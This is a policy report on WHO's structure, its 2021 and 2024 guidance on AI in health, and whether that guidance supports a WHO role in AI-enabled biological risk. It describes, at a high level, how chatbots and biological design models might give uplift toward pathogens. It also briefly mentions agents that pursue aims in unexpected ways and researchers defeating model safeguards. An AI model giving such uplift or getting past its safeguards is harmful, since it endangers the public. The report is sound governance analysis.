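# WHO's work on AI in health, and whether it supports a WHO role in AI-enabled biological risk

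## What WHO can do, and what AI-enabled biological risk means

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. Since 2021 it has published ethics guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) in health, covering uses such as diagnosis, clinical care and drug development. Over the same years, some biologists and security researchers have come to worry that AI could help people cause serious biological harm, such as an outbreak of a dangerous disease. Since WHO already advises on AI in health, should it also have duties when AI makes biological harm easier?

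WHO's duties could include writing advice for laboratories and governments, hosting negotiations, collecting reports of incidents or, a much bigger step, holding governments or AI developers to rules. How far WHO could go depends first on who makes its decisions and what effect they have on governments that oppose them.

### Who decides at WHO

WHO was founded in 1948. Its constitution makes it the "directing and coordinating authority on international health work", but most of that power rests with the governments that belong to it, the Member States. Their delegates meet every year, usually in May, as the World Health Assembly. According to *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), an overview by the American health-policy research group KFF, the Assembly chooses the Director-General, sets priorities and approves the budget. An Executive Board of 34 people with technical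 qualifications in health nominates the Director-General and carries out the Assembly's decisions.

The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus since 2017, leads the Secretariat, WHO's staff in Geneva, six regional offices and the country offices. Staff write guidance, track outbreaks and organise the meetings at which governments negotiate, but they cannot give themselves authority over a country or a company. Anyone who wants WHO to take on a binding role in AI therefore has to persuade governments and find the money. The budget for 2026–27 is $6.2 billion, 9% less than for the previous two years, and KFF reports that WHO cut almost 3,000 posts, 22% of its staff, in the first half of 2025. Voluntary contributions made up 83% of revenue in 2024–25, and donors often earmark them for particular activities, so a new task usually needs a donor willing to fund it.

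The number of WHO members is in dispute. WHO's *Governance* page gives 194, while KFF gives 193 because the United States announced in January 2026 that it had completed its withdrawal. WHO has questioned whether a country can withdraw while it still owes dues. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* reports that Member States then agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million remains unpaid. This suggests that they still treat the United States as a member. Argentina has also given notice, but in May 2026 the Assembly declined to formally recognise its departure (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO*). The American absence probably matters more for AI than for most health topics, since several of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose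 models are American.

### Guidance, resolutions, regulations and treaties

WHO produces four kinds of output that matter here, and they differ mainly in how far they bind a government.

WHO guidance is non-binding advice, published after consulting experts. WHO's handbook for guideline development (2025) describes guidelines, a formal type of guidance, as recommendations that help health workers, patients and others make informed decisions. Its standards require an objective assessment of the evidence and a clear account of who developed each recommendation and on what basis. Under WHO's internal manual, a technical unit in the Secretariat can decide to develop a guideline, but an internal review committee must approve its plan. Governments do not vote on the text. WHO's ethics documents on AI in health are all guidance, including the 2024 document on large multimodal models (generative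 AI models that accept several kinds of input, such as text and images, and produce varied output).

A resolution is a decision that Member States adopt in the Assembly. It carries political weight and can direct the Secretariat to act, but it does not legally bind governments. In May 2026 the Assembly adopted two resolutions that touch on AI, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. One concerns safety monitoring of medicines and vaccines. The other concerns teleradiology, the reading of medical images from a distance, and in it governments asked WHO to write guidance and give technical help. Carrying out a resolution also costs money. The estimate for the Secretariat's work on another resolution that year, on precision medicine, was $2.98 million.

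Under Article 21 of WHO's constitution, the Assembly can adopt regulations that bind every Member State except those that object in time. The main example is the International Health Regulations (IHR), which set out how countries report and respond to health events that may cross borders. After the Assembly amended the IHR in 2024, governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject the changes or enter reservations. Otherwise, the amendments took effect for them on 19 September 2025, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental body of developing countries. Some governments objected, and WHO's *International Health Regulations* overview lists the current text as in force for 182 of the 196 parties.

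Governments that belong to the IHR must notify WHO of events that could matter internationally "regardless of their origin or source". They would therefore have to report an outbreak that somebody caused with the help of AI, just as they would a natural one, once they had noticed it. Whether WHO could use its regulatory power on the AI models themselves, before any outbreak, is a separate legal question. The measures that the Director-General recommends when declaring an international emergency are not binding, as the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* page emphasizes.

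Treaties, which the Assembly adopts under Article 19, bind only the countries that ratify them, whereas a regulation binds even a government that does nothing. The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control of 2003 is the established example of a treaty, and the Pandemic Agreement shows how slow the process can be. The Assembly adopted it in May 2025, with 124 countries in favour and 11 abstaining. Heads of state cannot sign it until governments agree an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits, and a signature alone does not bind a country, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Outlines Long Road Ahead Before Pandemic Agreement Comes into Force*. In November 2026 governments were still negotiating the annex and aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

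### Two routes from AI to biological harm

AI-enabled biological risk is the risk that AI helps people cause serious biological harm, by accident or on purpose. AI can add to that risk in two ways, which involve different kinds of models and probably different kinds of people.

One route to this risk is through general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. A person without training might use one to find and understand relevant knowledge, and to get advice when an attempt fails. *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI* describes this kind of help, which experts expect to lower the barriers for malicious actors. It was published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Much of the underlying biology is already in textbooks and journals, so the important measure is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task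 with an AI system than with the means they would otherwise have. In 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers, went further. It wrote in the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* that language models can already give "meaningful technical guidance" across the process of engineering a pathogen. Only tests can show how much that guidance would help a real novice.

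The other route runs through biological AI models, which are trained on data such as protein or genome sequences to predict or design molecules. They typically produce a sequence or a structure, not an explanation in words. The worry here is less about novices and more about how severe the worst harm could be. The signatories of the NTI statement fear that such tools could help a skilled group design a pathogen that spreads more easily or causes worse disease than anything in nature. They concede that building a working virus from an AI design "is not trivial", but the field has moved some way in that direction. *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American research organisation RAND, opens with an experiment in which scientists used AI models to design entirely new viruses that infect bacteria, not humans.

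AI agents, systems that carry out many steps in a row towards a goal, may combine the two routes. If an agent can read the literature, plan experiments and run design software, its user needs less expertise to benefit from the software. NTI also raises the possibility of accidents, in which an agent pursues a legitimate scientific aim in an unexpected way. Another concern in the statement is that AI could weaken defences, for example by helping someone evade outbreak surveillance, medical treatments or companies' checks on synthetic DNA orders.

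These harms would not all need the same degree of governance. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* page names two as the minimum to govern. AI might make it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, or to create new pathogens. In both cases the Center limits its concern to agents that could start a pandemic. It includes pandemics among animals and plants, though a human health agency would not ordinarily handle those among plants.

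These are all expert warnings, not measurements, so they make the question worth asking but don't establish how large the risk is. They are also less independent of one another than they look, because Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins center and Steph Guerra, the RAND researcher in the podcast, both signed the NTI statement. The signatories call the timeline uncertain and say only that the worst kind of misuse could be feasible "within the next few years" without better safeguards.

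### Patient safety and misuse

People use the phrase "AI safety in health" for two different questions. One is whether an AI tool used in care is safe for patients. The other is whether an AI model can help someone cause an outbreak.

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that reads chest X-rays. The developer trained it on patients in another country, and it misses tuberculosis in some of the hospital's patients. Those patients are harmed, and the developer, the regulator that approved the tool and the hospital share the responsibility. The evidence is fairly easy to describe, because someone can compare the tool's readings with confirmed diagnoses in local patients and count the errors. If there are too many, the hospital stops using the tool.

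A person who wants to cause an outbreak could ask a general-purpose model for help and get correct, useful answers without the model malfunctioning. The people in danger, possibly on another continent, would never have used the model or agreed to any risk from it. The person who asked would bear the blame, but the developer decided what the model would answer and who could use it, and governments decided what rules the developer had to meet. Because the first case of harm may be an epidemic, the evidence has to come beforehand, from dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model can give significant help towards serious harm. Testers have to use stand-ins for the dangerous task, and they may be unable to publish their results in full without helping people who want to cause harm.

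Greater accuracy makes an AI tool better for hospital patients, but accuracy about pathogens also makes a model more useful to someone planning an outbreak. A good patient-safety score is therefore no evidence about the risk of misuse. The safeguards can also conflict, since a model that refuses every question about infectious disease would be harder to misuse but worse for a doctor. The same general-purpose model may answer both a nurse and someone seeking to cause harm.

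WHO's published work on AI in health is mostly about cases like the hospital's. WHO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* lists a framework for the evidence that developers should produce for AI-based medical devices, as well as briefs on ageism, traditional medicine, and sexual and reproductive health. A September 2026 report on research ethics has a similar focus. According to Rai's *WHO calls for stronger ethics oversight of AI-related health research*, WHO warns in the report that AI research may yield results that hold in one population and fail in another. The report comes closer to the question of misuse where it covers AI research that escapes ethics review because it involves no human participants, as work on a biological AI model easily could. But the risks that Rai lists from the report are privacy, bias, fairness, transparency, accountability and hasty deployment,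 and do not include outbreaks.

### Three possible answers

WHO's work on AI in health could be a base for a wider role. WHO has already considered general-purpose models, it knows how to gather experts and turn their views into advice, and health ministries are used to hearing from it on AI. On this view, moving from the safety of patients to the safety of whole populations would extend existing work. Supporters would have to show that something specific carries over, because the two areas clearly need different kinds of evidence.

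WHO's work on AI in health can also be read as showing the limits of its role in AI-enabled biological risk. Governments have asked WHO to help them use AI well in care, and WHO describes its goal as helping Member States "take AI to the people". An organisation that promotes a technology may be badly placed to police it. KFF counts among WHO's problems that its responsibilities have grown over time with little growth in core funding. WHO has also just lost more than a fifth of its staff, so it has reason to be careful about taking on more.

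WHO's work on AI in health may also have little bearing on whether it has a role in AI-enabled biological risk. WHO's claim to a role, if it has one, may rest on its outbreak duties under the IHR and its separate guidance on biosecurity. Testing models before release may be a job for developers and national governments, whatever WHO has written.

Whether WHO's record on AI in health supports a role in AI-enabled biological risk may also depend on the task. That record could be a fair reason to let WHO advise governments on AI and laboratory research, but no reason to let it test AI models.

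## How WHO wrote its ethics guidance on AI for health, and what followed

In September 2019 the Director-General appointed a group of outside experts to examine the growing use of AI in health care. Two departments of WHO's Science Division, one for digital health and one for research, led the project, according to WHO's page about the group. The group's main product, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, came out on 28 June 2021, and WHO (2021) presented it as the first global report on AI in health. It is 165 pages long, according to The Next Web's *The first WHO report on AI in healthcare is a mixed bag* (2021). A year later the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, reissued the text. The acknowledgements in ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022) show who did what.

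### Who wrote it, and how they agreed

WHO says the group had 20 experts, but the acknowledgements list 21. They worked in 17 countries, including Uganda, Tunisia, Japan and Chile, mostly at universities and research institutes. Their fields were public health, medicine, law, human rights, technology and ethics. None represented a biosafety or biosecurity organisation. Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich and Partha Majumder of India's National Institute of Biomedical Genomics chaired the group. Two WHO officials, Andreas Reis from the health ethics unit and Sameer Pujari from the digital health department, ran the project. A consultant, Rohit Malpani, was the lead writer. This suggests the experts acted more as advisers than as drafters.

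Meetings began by October 2019 with presentations to the group. Outside speakers over the course of the project included people from Google, the Chinese technology company Tencent, Médecins Sans Frontières and *The Lancet*. Observers came from the American medicines regulator, the OECD, UNESCO and the drug company Takeda, among others. In 2020, members of the group also prepared interim guidance on phone apps that trace contacts of people with COVID-19.

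WHO had a draft, *Draft Guidance document* (2021), by January 2021, and it went to an online meeting of the focus group on AI for health that WHO ran with ITU. WHO also names 27 external reviewers, three of them from Privacy International, a UK campaign group. Accounts of how long the work took differ slightly. WHO describes eighteen months of deliberation, while the launch text, which the Asian Development Bank (ADB) carried on its website, describes two years of consultations. The time from appointment to publication was 21 months.

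The group agreed on its principles by consensus. It estimated that other bodies had published about 100 proposals for AI principles in the previous decade. One study comparing such proposals found the most agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm and responsibility, and much less attention to privacy, solidarity or sustainability. The experts based their own list on four moral requirements they considered uncontroversial: avoid harming others, promote well-being where possible, treat people fairly, and respect people's ability to decide about their own lives. They then chose the principles they considered most suitable for health.

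Consensus shows that people from quite different fields and countries could all accept the list, but little more, because principles this general are fairly easy to accept. It is still a sensible method for questions of value, such as whether a patient deserves an explanation, because experiments can't settle them. It would be a poor way to establish uplift, which has to be measured.

### The six principles

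The principles, with the main things that WHO asks for under each, are:

- **Protect autonomy.** People stay in control of health systems and medical decisions. Patients keep their privacy and give valid consent.
- **Promote human well-being, safety and the public interest.** AI should not harm people. Tools meet regulatory requirements for safety, accuracy and efficacy in well-defined uses, and developers, funders and users keep measuring how they perform.
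- **Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility.** Developers publish or document enough about a tool, before anyone deploys it, for the public to debate it and for auditors to find out what went wrong.
- **Foster responsibility and accountability.** Somebody answers for a tool's errors, and the people it harms can question decisions and obtain redress.
- **Ensure inclusiveness and equity.** Tools work for people of every background and in poorer countries, and developers share them as widely as possible.
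- **Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable.** Institutions keep checking whether a tool meets a real need, and may stop using it if it does not. They also limit its energy use and prepare staff for changes in their jobs.

Disagreement tends to start when two of these principles conflict. A developer may have to give up some accuracy to make a model easier to explain, or the reverse. Some people would put transparency first, but the expert group thought this might ask too much of medicine, where doctors have often used treatments before anyone understood how they worked. The group suggested it may matter more that a doctor knows how developers validated a system and whether a particular use falls within the range they tested.

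### From a principle to a recommendation

The experts state the safety principle broadly, then narrow it to things a regulator can check. Developers should meet the safety requirements before deployment and keep measuring afterwards, mainly because an error in a widely used algorithm could harm thousands of people in a short time, while a doctor who misjudges a case usually harms one patient. WHO's example is the contact-tracing app of the United Kingdom's National Health Service (NHS), which up to 19 million people had downloaded. Because of a programming mistake, the app told users to isolate only after they had been next to a highly infectious person for five times as long as the NHS considered risky.

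WHO therefore recommends that governments pass laws requiring public agencies and companies to carry out impact assessments, which are studies of a technology's likely consequences. The assessments should cover ethics, human rights, safety and data protection throughout an AI system's life. An independent third party should audit them before and after the system comes into use, and the results should be public.

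WHO could cite only partial precedents for a law requiring companies to assess their effects on human rights. The European Union's data protection law required companies to assess the risks of processing personal data. In the United States, two senators had introduced a bill in 2019 to make companies study and correct flawed algorithms, but Congress had not passed it. WHO therefore also recommended that companies assess their effects on human rights even where no law requires it.

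The guidance's most useful case on transparency comes from Argentina. In 2017 the province of Salta signed an agreement with Microsoft to use AI to prevent adolescent pregnancy. Supporters claimed that the algorithm could predict with 86% accuracy whether an adolescent would become pregnant. Local experts then found that the data used to test the algorithm were almost identical to the data used to train it, so the figure was weak evidence of how well it would predict new cases. The data were also unsuitable because they came from a survey that recorded age, ethnicity, household conditions and whether the person was pregnant at the time. They could at best identify people who were or had been pregnant. Predicting a pregnancy would have required data from five or six years earlier.

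Maria Paz Canales, the expert group member who wrote up the case, argued that these flaws would have been easier to find if the developers had been more open about their data and the reasoning behind the model. Other provinces went on using the system, as did Brazil and Colombia. WHO recommends that designers make sure the people affected understand what task a system performs, what it needs to perform that task safely and what might make it perform worse. In practice, a developer would disclose the source of the data, how they were collected and labelled, and the model's known limits.

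WHO does not specify an error rate above which a tool should be withdrawn or a minimum amount of disclosure, so regulators have to set both thresholds. This is probably unavoidable because the guidance covers everything from X-ray software to hospital scheduling.

### Misuse, security and weapons

When WHO launched the guidance, Tedros said that AI, like all technology, "can also be misused and cause harm", according to the text ADB carried. How relevant this is to biological risk depends on what kinds of misuse WHO had in mind.

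In the summary of the text that ITU reissued, WHO writes that the group recommended ways to avoid misuse that undermines "human rights and legal obligations". Most of the examples that follow concern governments, companies and doctors who hold information on patients. In one, Singapore's government admitted in early 2021 that police could use data from its contact-tracing app in criminal investigations, after assuring people that they could not. WHO also treats predicting psychotic episodes from people's speech without their consent as misuse.

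A separate section on safety and cybersecurity covers wrong recommendations, faulty code, and tools that a developer has rigged for profit, which WHO compares to a car manufacturer hiding its true emissions. The hostile outsiders it describes are hackers, who might shut down a hospital's systems, hold its data to ransom, or alter an algorithm's training data so that it gives bad advice. In all of these cases, the AI tool or its data is the target, or the tool works badly. None of them covers someone who gets good answers from a well-made model and uses them to cause an outbreak.

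WHO mentions weapons once, in passing, when it refers to autonomous systems for warfare in a discussion of whether people can keep meaningful control over machines. The chapters on uses of AI, principles, ethical challenges and design contain nothing on biological weapons, biosecurity or dual-use research (research that people could also use to do harm), and no heading in the later chapters on liability and governance names these subjects. When WHO discusses outbreaks, it presents AI as a way to help detect and manage them. For instance, it mentions that HealthMap, an online data-mining tool, issued a bulletin on a new pneumonia in Wuhan at the end of December 2019.

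The guidance does discuss a biological AI model, AlphaFold. In December 2020 DeepMind announced that AlphaFold could reliably predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein. WHO welcomed this as a help in developing medicines. Its one ethical concern was about ownership, because public and charitable researchers, and researchers in poorer countries, might get access only on commercial terms. This concern follows from the principle on equity, under which developers should share AI as widely as possible. WHO also suggests open-source software as a way to make AI more inclusive. The guidance therefore favours openness by default for biological AI models.

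That default may well be right for a tool that predicts protein shapes. It is much less obviously right for one that could help design a pathogen, because wide access would also include the few people who want to cause harm. Anyone building on the 2021 guidance would have to deal with this conflict, not just add pathogens to a list of risks.

A government that wanted to restrict a dangerous model could cite two parts of the guidance. The rule that AI should not harm people isn't limited to patients, and WHO writes that governments should ban or restrict AI that endangers human rights or breaks the other principles. The government would still have to work out which models are dangerous and how to test them, since the chapters on principles and design give no method for either.

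### What happens after publication

Like all WHO guidance, the 2021 text is not binding, and WHO does not inspect hospitals or companies to see whether they follow it. ITU's edition includes a note that the text is informative and contains no mandatory provisions. WHO wrote it mainly for health ministries. To put a recommendation into effect, a ministry has to turn it into a law, a licensing condition or a rule for what hospitals may buy. Regulators then apply the rule and courts deal with complaints. The annex gives practical advice to developers, ministries and health-care providers, which WHO describes as only a starting point for their own discussions.

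The guidance would be most useful in countries whose governments are least able to act on it. By WHO's own account, many of the institutions that would have to carry it out are weak or missing. Most countries had no laws or regulations on AI in health care in 2021, and WHO warned that regulators in low- and middle-income countries may lack the expertise to assess the technology.

WHO also criticizes the ethics codes that technology companies write for themselves. It says the public has little part in writing them, companies check their own compliance, and nobody can enforce them in court. WHO's own drafting process was better because it involved outside experts and reviewers, but its guidance is no more enforceable than a company's code.

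Non-binding texts can still have influence. WHO gives the example of the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's 36 members adopted them in May 2019, and a month later the G20 governments endorsed principles based on them. But the OECD principles had a political commitment behind them because governments adopted them, while the WHO principles rest on the agreement of an expert group.

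It is hard to tell how far countries have adopted WHO's principles, because a government can arrive at similar ones without reading WHO's guidance. Rai reports that in 2023 the Indian Council of Medical Research published guidelines on AI that cover autonomy, safety, privacy, accountability, fairness, equity and informed consent. Most of these match WHO's list, and Roli Mathur of the same council was a member of WHO's expert group, so some influence seems likely. But most of these themes were also common in earlier sets of principles. Counting the countries with a national strategy on AI in health would not show WHO's influence either, unless the strategies cited WHO or ministries reported changing their plans because of it.

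ITU provides one clear case of adoption. The joint focus group approved the guidance as its first official output at a meeting in Berlin in June 2022. Reis and Pujari edited this version as well, and Reis was already chair of the group's ethics working group and Pujari a vice-chair of the focus group. The approval is therefore weak evidence that the guidance persuaded anyone new.

In *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance*, Privacy International found the guidance thorough overall and hoped governments would take it into account. Its main criticism was that WHO should do more to challenge the assumption that AI will necessarily bring benefits. This criticism seems only partly fair. WHO warns against "techno-optimism" and lists several reasons not to use AI at all, including unproven accuracy, poor infrastructure and cost. However, it also says it discusses the risks "not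 to dissuade potential use of AI for health" but to help AI fulfil its promise.

### The line of documents up to 2026

WHO wrote in 2021 that it might issue further guidance for particular tools. BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025), an overview from an Italian biolaw website, identifies the core of WHO's approach as the 2021 guidance, the 2023 regulatory considerations and the 2024 guidance on large multimodal models. The same expert group guided the 2024 document. WHO has also published shorter papers on single subjects, such as the use of AI to develop and deliver medicines.

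In May 2026 the Assembly adopted two resolutions touching on AI. In the one on teleradiology, governments asked WHO for guidance, which is not how the ethics work began. If WHO wanted to write about AI and pathogens, a similar request would give its staff a stronger mandate than a decision by the Secretariat alone.

In June WHO (2026) announced a discussion paper, *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy*, on how AI changes health policymaking, from defining a problem and designing options to assessing the effects. Alain Labrique, WHO's director for data, digital health, analytics and AI, said that the debate on AI had concentrated on clinical care and that governments need a common framework for the whole policy process. He called the paper a starting point. It extends WHO's work from clinical care to policymaking, but still focuses on the quality of decisions and the evidence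 behind them. Its stated subject does not include biological misuse.

WHO's September report on research ethics, *Artificial Intelligence-related health research: ethics review and oversight* (WHO, 2026), comes closer to laboratory work. WHO specialists in research ethics, science and digital health developed it together. According to Rai, they divide the field into research that applies AI to health data, research that uses AI to help with the work itself, for example by developing hypotheses, and research on how well AI tools perform. They also worry that AI can go from experiment to product much faster than other medical technologies, so a problem that researchers miss can soon reach patients.

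Their main proposal is to spread oversight more widely. Ethics committees would remain central, with more training and money, but WHO wants funders, data access committees, scientific journals, professional societies and regulators to share the work. It also recommends ethics training and certification for researchers, and more local leadership when researchers from richer countries use data from people in poorer ones.

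AI-assisted research could include an experiment in which an AI system proposes changes to a virus. The additional overseers could also question it, since a funder can refuse the money and a journal can refuse to print the method. But if they looked only for the risks that Rai lists, such as bias and loss of privacy, they could approve the experiment without asking what the virus might do. WHO covers that kind of research in a separate framework for the life sciences, published in 2022.

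## The 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, stage by stage

In 2021 WHO had no evidence that generative AI would soon be widely used in health care, so its first guidance did not examine it. ChatGPT then gained an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. WHO went back to its expert group, which met every two weeks for about four months to work out how the six principles apply to such models. WHO (2024) published *Guidance on large multi-modal models* on 18 January 2024. It contains more than 40 recommendations for governments, technology companies and health-care providers, according to *Public health round-up*, a March 2024 news column. WHO names eight outside reviewers, compared with 27 in 2021, and none of the eight worked for a biosafety or biosecurity organisation.

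WHO uses "large multimodal model" (LMM) and "general-purpose foundation model" interchangeably, though it adds that nobody yet knows whether these models can do a wide range of tasks. The term includes text-only chatbots as well as medical models that learn from images, patient records, and genomic and protein data, so it overlaps with biological AI models.

### Five uses in health

The guidance starts with possible uses of LMMs in health. In diagnosis and clinical care, a doctor might ask a model to suggest a rare disease or draft a reply to a patient. WHO cites an American study in which independent evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to doctors' for nearly 80% of 195 questions from an online forum, but evaluators' preferences don't show that patients would do better. WHO also cites a study in which language models made things up between 3% and 27% of the time when asked only to summarise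 a simple set of facts.

Patients may use LMMs to understand an illness or find a clinical trial, with risks that include manipulation and loss of privacy. Health workers may use them for paperwork, but a small change to a prompt can produce a completely different patient record. Medical and nursing students could practise on simulated patients, but might learn a model's mistakes.

The remaining use, scientific research and drug development, is the closest to biological risk. Researchers can use LMMs to write and summarise papers, analyse data and design new compounds with specific properties. WHO warns that nobody is accountable for text a model wrote, that models invent references and favour research from rich countries, that their use may undermine trust in peer review, and that poorer scientists may not be able to pay for them. WHO left its concerns about AI in drug development to a separate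 publication. The guidance does not mention that users could also design compounds with harmful properties.

WHO's one detailed example of a biological AI model is ESMFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. Meta disbanded the team behind it in 2023, after the team had used it to build a database of more than 600 million structures. WHO saw this as a case of commercial pressure displacing work that benefits public health, and feared that Meta might stop paying to keep the database online. As with AlphaFold in 2021, WHO worried that researchers might lose access to the model, and did not discuss who else might use it.

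### Development

The rest of the guidance covers three stages, each with a different kind of actor. A developer, often a large technology company, builds the model. A provider adapts it for a particular purpose, for example by training it further or building it into other software. A deployer, such as a hospital or health ministry, puts the product into use. One company can fill all three roles. At each stage WHO asks who is best placed to deal with a risk, what they can do, which ethical principles they must uphold, and what governments should require.

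WHO lists "at least eight" risks that nobody can correct later and makes developers responsible for them. Bias and privacy depend largely on the training data, which a hospital cannot change. Labour concerns involve the workers, often in poorer countries, who filter violent material out of that data for low pay. The carbon and water footprints can be large. WHO cites an estimate of 3.4 gigawatt-hours to train one model, about what 300 American households use in a year. WHO also lists false information, together with hate speech, and safety and cybersecurity. An item on the "epistemic authority" of humans reflects the fear that people will come to treat models, which do not understand what they produce, as the source of knowledge in medicine and science. The remaining risk is exclusive control, meaning a few companies could own the models health systems depend on.

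WHO therefore advises developers to train their programmers in ethics, be open about their data, and involve doctors, scientists and patients in the design. It suggests that they look for faults early with a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines failures and works back to their causes. It also recommends red teaming, in which testers try to provoke undesirable behaviour in realistic simulations so that the developer can correct it. WHO's example of undesirable behaviour is a biased opinion.

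WHO also repeats a recommendation from 2021 that developers design models for "well-defined tasks" and predict their secondary outcomes. That advice fits X-ray-reading models much better than general-purpose ones, which WHO itself says people can use in ways nobody anticipated.

WHO wants governments to require developers to achieve certain outcomes, which could include predictability, safety, cybersecurity and corrigibility (being open to correction). It also wants governments to introduce audits of the initial stages of development. It refers to a proposal for three kinds of audit, covering the company's governance, the model, and the products that others build on the model. Product audits would come later, once a product exists. WHO does not specify what auditors should test for or what findings should stop a release, so governments would have to decide both.

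WHO says open models cost less to build on and let outsiders examine the code and data, but warns that they are vulnerable to misuse. It cites researchers who used open systems to develop ways around safeguards, and found that these could also defeat the safeguards of closed systems. It also notes that after Meta's model leaked, anyone could download it and run it on a laptop. WHO still recommends that governments encourage open models by requiring developers who use public money or publicly owned intellectual property to make their models widely accessible. It also wants governments to support open research in public facilities "under controlled conditions", but does not attach that condition to the requirement for wide access.

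### Provision

WHO wants a regulatory agency to assess and approve LMMs and applications intended for health care before they reach patients. It says companies should have to prove that their products work, since nobody should assume that an LMM is safe or better than existing methods. It also says hospitals should not experiment with a clinical decision support tool outside an authorised clinical trial until a regulator has approved it. Regulators may also allow supervised tests in real clinics, known as regulatory sandboxes.

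WHO also recommends that governments require independently audited impact assessments, as it did in 2021. Regulators may need to see the source code, training data and model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves). WHO insists that every tool used in health care should respect human rights, even one a government considers low-risk. It worries that if governments rank tools only by risk, some harmful ones will escape assessment.

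A developer that does not want its model used in medicine can refuse to license it for medical use, block medical questions or attach a warning to the answers. WHO cites one regulator's view that a general-purpose model is unlikely to count as a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. Chatbots that give medical advice probably do count as medical devices under American and European rules. Whether a medical regulator examines a model can therefore depend largely on what its developer says it is for.

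### Deployment

Some risks remain after approval, because a model's answers can change over time and people may use it in unexpected ways. WHO recommends that governments require independent third parties to conduct audits and impact assessments when an LMM is deployed on a large scale. The results should be public and show how outcomes differ by type of user, for example by age, race or disability.

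WHO says hospitals and other deployers should avoid using a model in settings it does not suit, and should warn people clearly about known errors. In some cases they should suspend the model even if no law requires it. WHO also wants them to keep prices affordable and ask for models in more languages. Ministries and universities should train health workers to recognise a model's limits. WHO also says public buyers can write conditions into their contracts, which may be the most practical means of control in a country without a capable regulator.

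Governments could also hold developers or providers responsible for "inaccurate, false or toxic" output that they took no steps to correct. WHO recommends that victims be able to claim compensation however hard it is to decide who was to blame. It discusses strict liability as one option, under which a company would have to pay for harm even if nobody could show it had been careless. WHO recognises that this could discourage the use of more sophisticated models, but thinks it might also make companies less willing to release them before anyone understands the risks.

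### Biological misuse and the scope of the guidance

WHO does not list biological misuse among the eight developer risks, and a search of the whole text does not find it under another name. The word "biological" appears once, in a passage about medical students asking a model to explain bodily processes. "Weapon" appears only in a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. "Pathogen", "dual use" and "biosecurity" do not appear, even in the section on research and drug development. The malicious acts WHO does mention are stealing data, defrauding users and attacking hospital systems.

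At the launch, WHO's chief scientist Jeremy Farrar said that generative AI could improve health care only if those who develop, regulate and use it "identify and fully account for the associated risks", according to Gavi, the vaccine alliance. The omission of biological risk is not surprising in a document about medical tools, but it matters to anyone citing the document as a basis for a WHO role in that area.

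Such an argument would rest mainly on one sentence about scope. WHO writes that most of its findings and recommendations on development "could apply to all general-purpose foundation models", but that it intends the guidance for models that are or may be used in health care and medicine.

This sentence can be read as an opening for a wider WHO role. "May be used" covers almost any capable chatbot, since patients can ask it about their symptoms, so an audit of the model's development would examine a system that millions of other people use for other purposes. Down To Earth's *WHO releases guidelines for multi-modal generative AI in healthcare* also notes in its headline that the guidelines resonate with recommendations for other sectors. WHO promised that updates would keep up with "the health consequences of the use of LMMs beyond health care and medicine", which would clearly include an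 outbreak caused with a model's help.

The same sentence can be read as a limit, since WHO says which models it has in mind. Elsewhere, WHO makes no recommendation on whether regulators should assess all foundation models regardless of use, or only the largest. Its experts feared that if the rules covered models of every size, only the biggest companies could afford to comply, which would entrench their dominance. That concern is reasonable, but limiting assessment to the largest models could miss a smaller biological AI model.

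WHO's treatment of another harm from outside medicine also supports the narrower reading. WHO says the report does not address deepfakes and other abuse of women and girls through technology, but that the subject "merits broader consideration by WHO" because of the effects on health. WHO wrote no similar sentence about biological misuse. The limit therefore probably better describes what WHO meant in 2024, while the opening fairly describes what it could do in a revision, particularly given its promise to follow health consequences beyond medicine.

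### One model, two users

Suppose a company builds a general-purpose model and sells access to it. A software firm turns the model into an infectious-disease assistant for hospital doctors. The company also offers the model to the public as a chatbot, and someone who wants to cause an outbreak asks it for help with laboratory work that keeps failing.

During development, the guidance applies to the company because doctors may use its model. Red teaming could reveal that the model gives dangerous help if the testers include people who know which questions to ask. WHO's list of people to involve in design includes scientific researchers but no security specialists. A pre-mortem could also identify deliberate misuse if someone on the team thinks of it. An early government audit is the strongest safeguard at this stage because it does not depend on the company anticipating misuse, but the auditors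 would need instructions to look for biological misuse.

Most of the eight risks would not prompt anyone to consider the attacker. He does not need the model to be biased or wrong, and it may help him without any breach of cybersecurity. WHO's advice to keep training data accurate and up to date is sensible for the doctor, but on its own it would also make the model more useful to the attacker.

At the provision stage, a regulator examines the hospital assistant. It might find that the assistant recommends drugs that are unavailable locally, and refuse approval until the software firm fixes this. The attacker uses the public chatbot instead. If the company makes no medical claims for the chatbot, a medical regulator may have no reason to examine it.

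WHO wants developers as well as providers to assess safety, so an impact assessment could close this gap if "safety" included the safety of people who never use the model. WHO also wants the results published but allows for "proprietary or sensitive information", so an assessor could probably publish a conclusion and give the details about pathogens only to a regulator.

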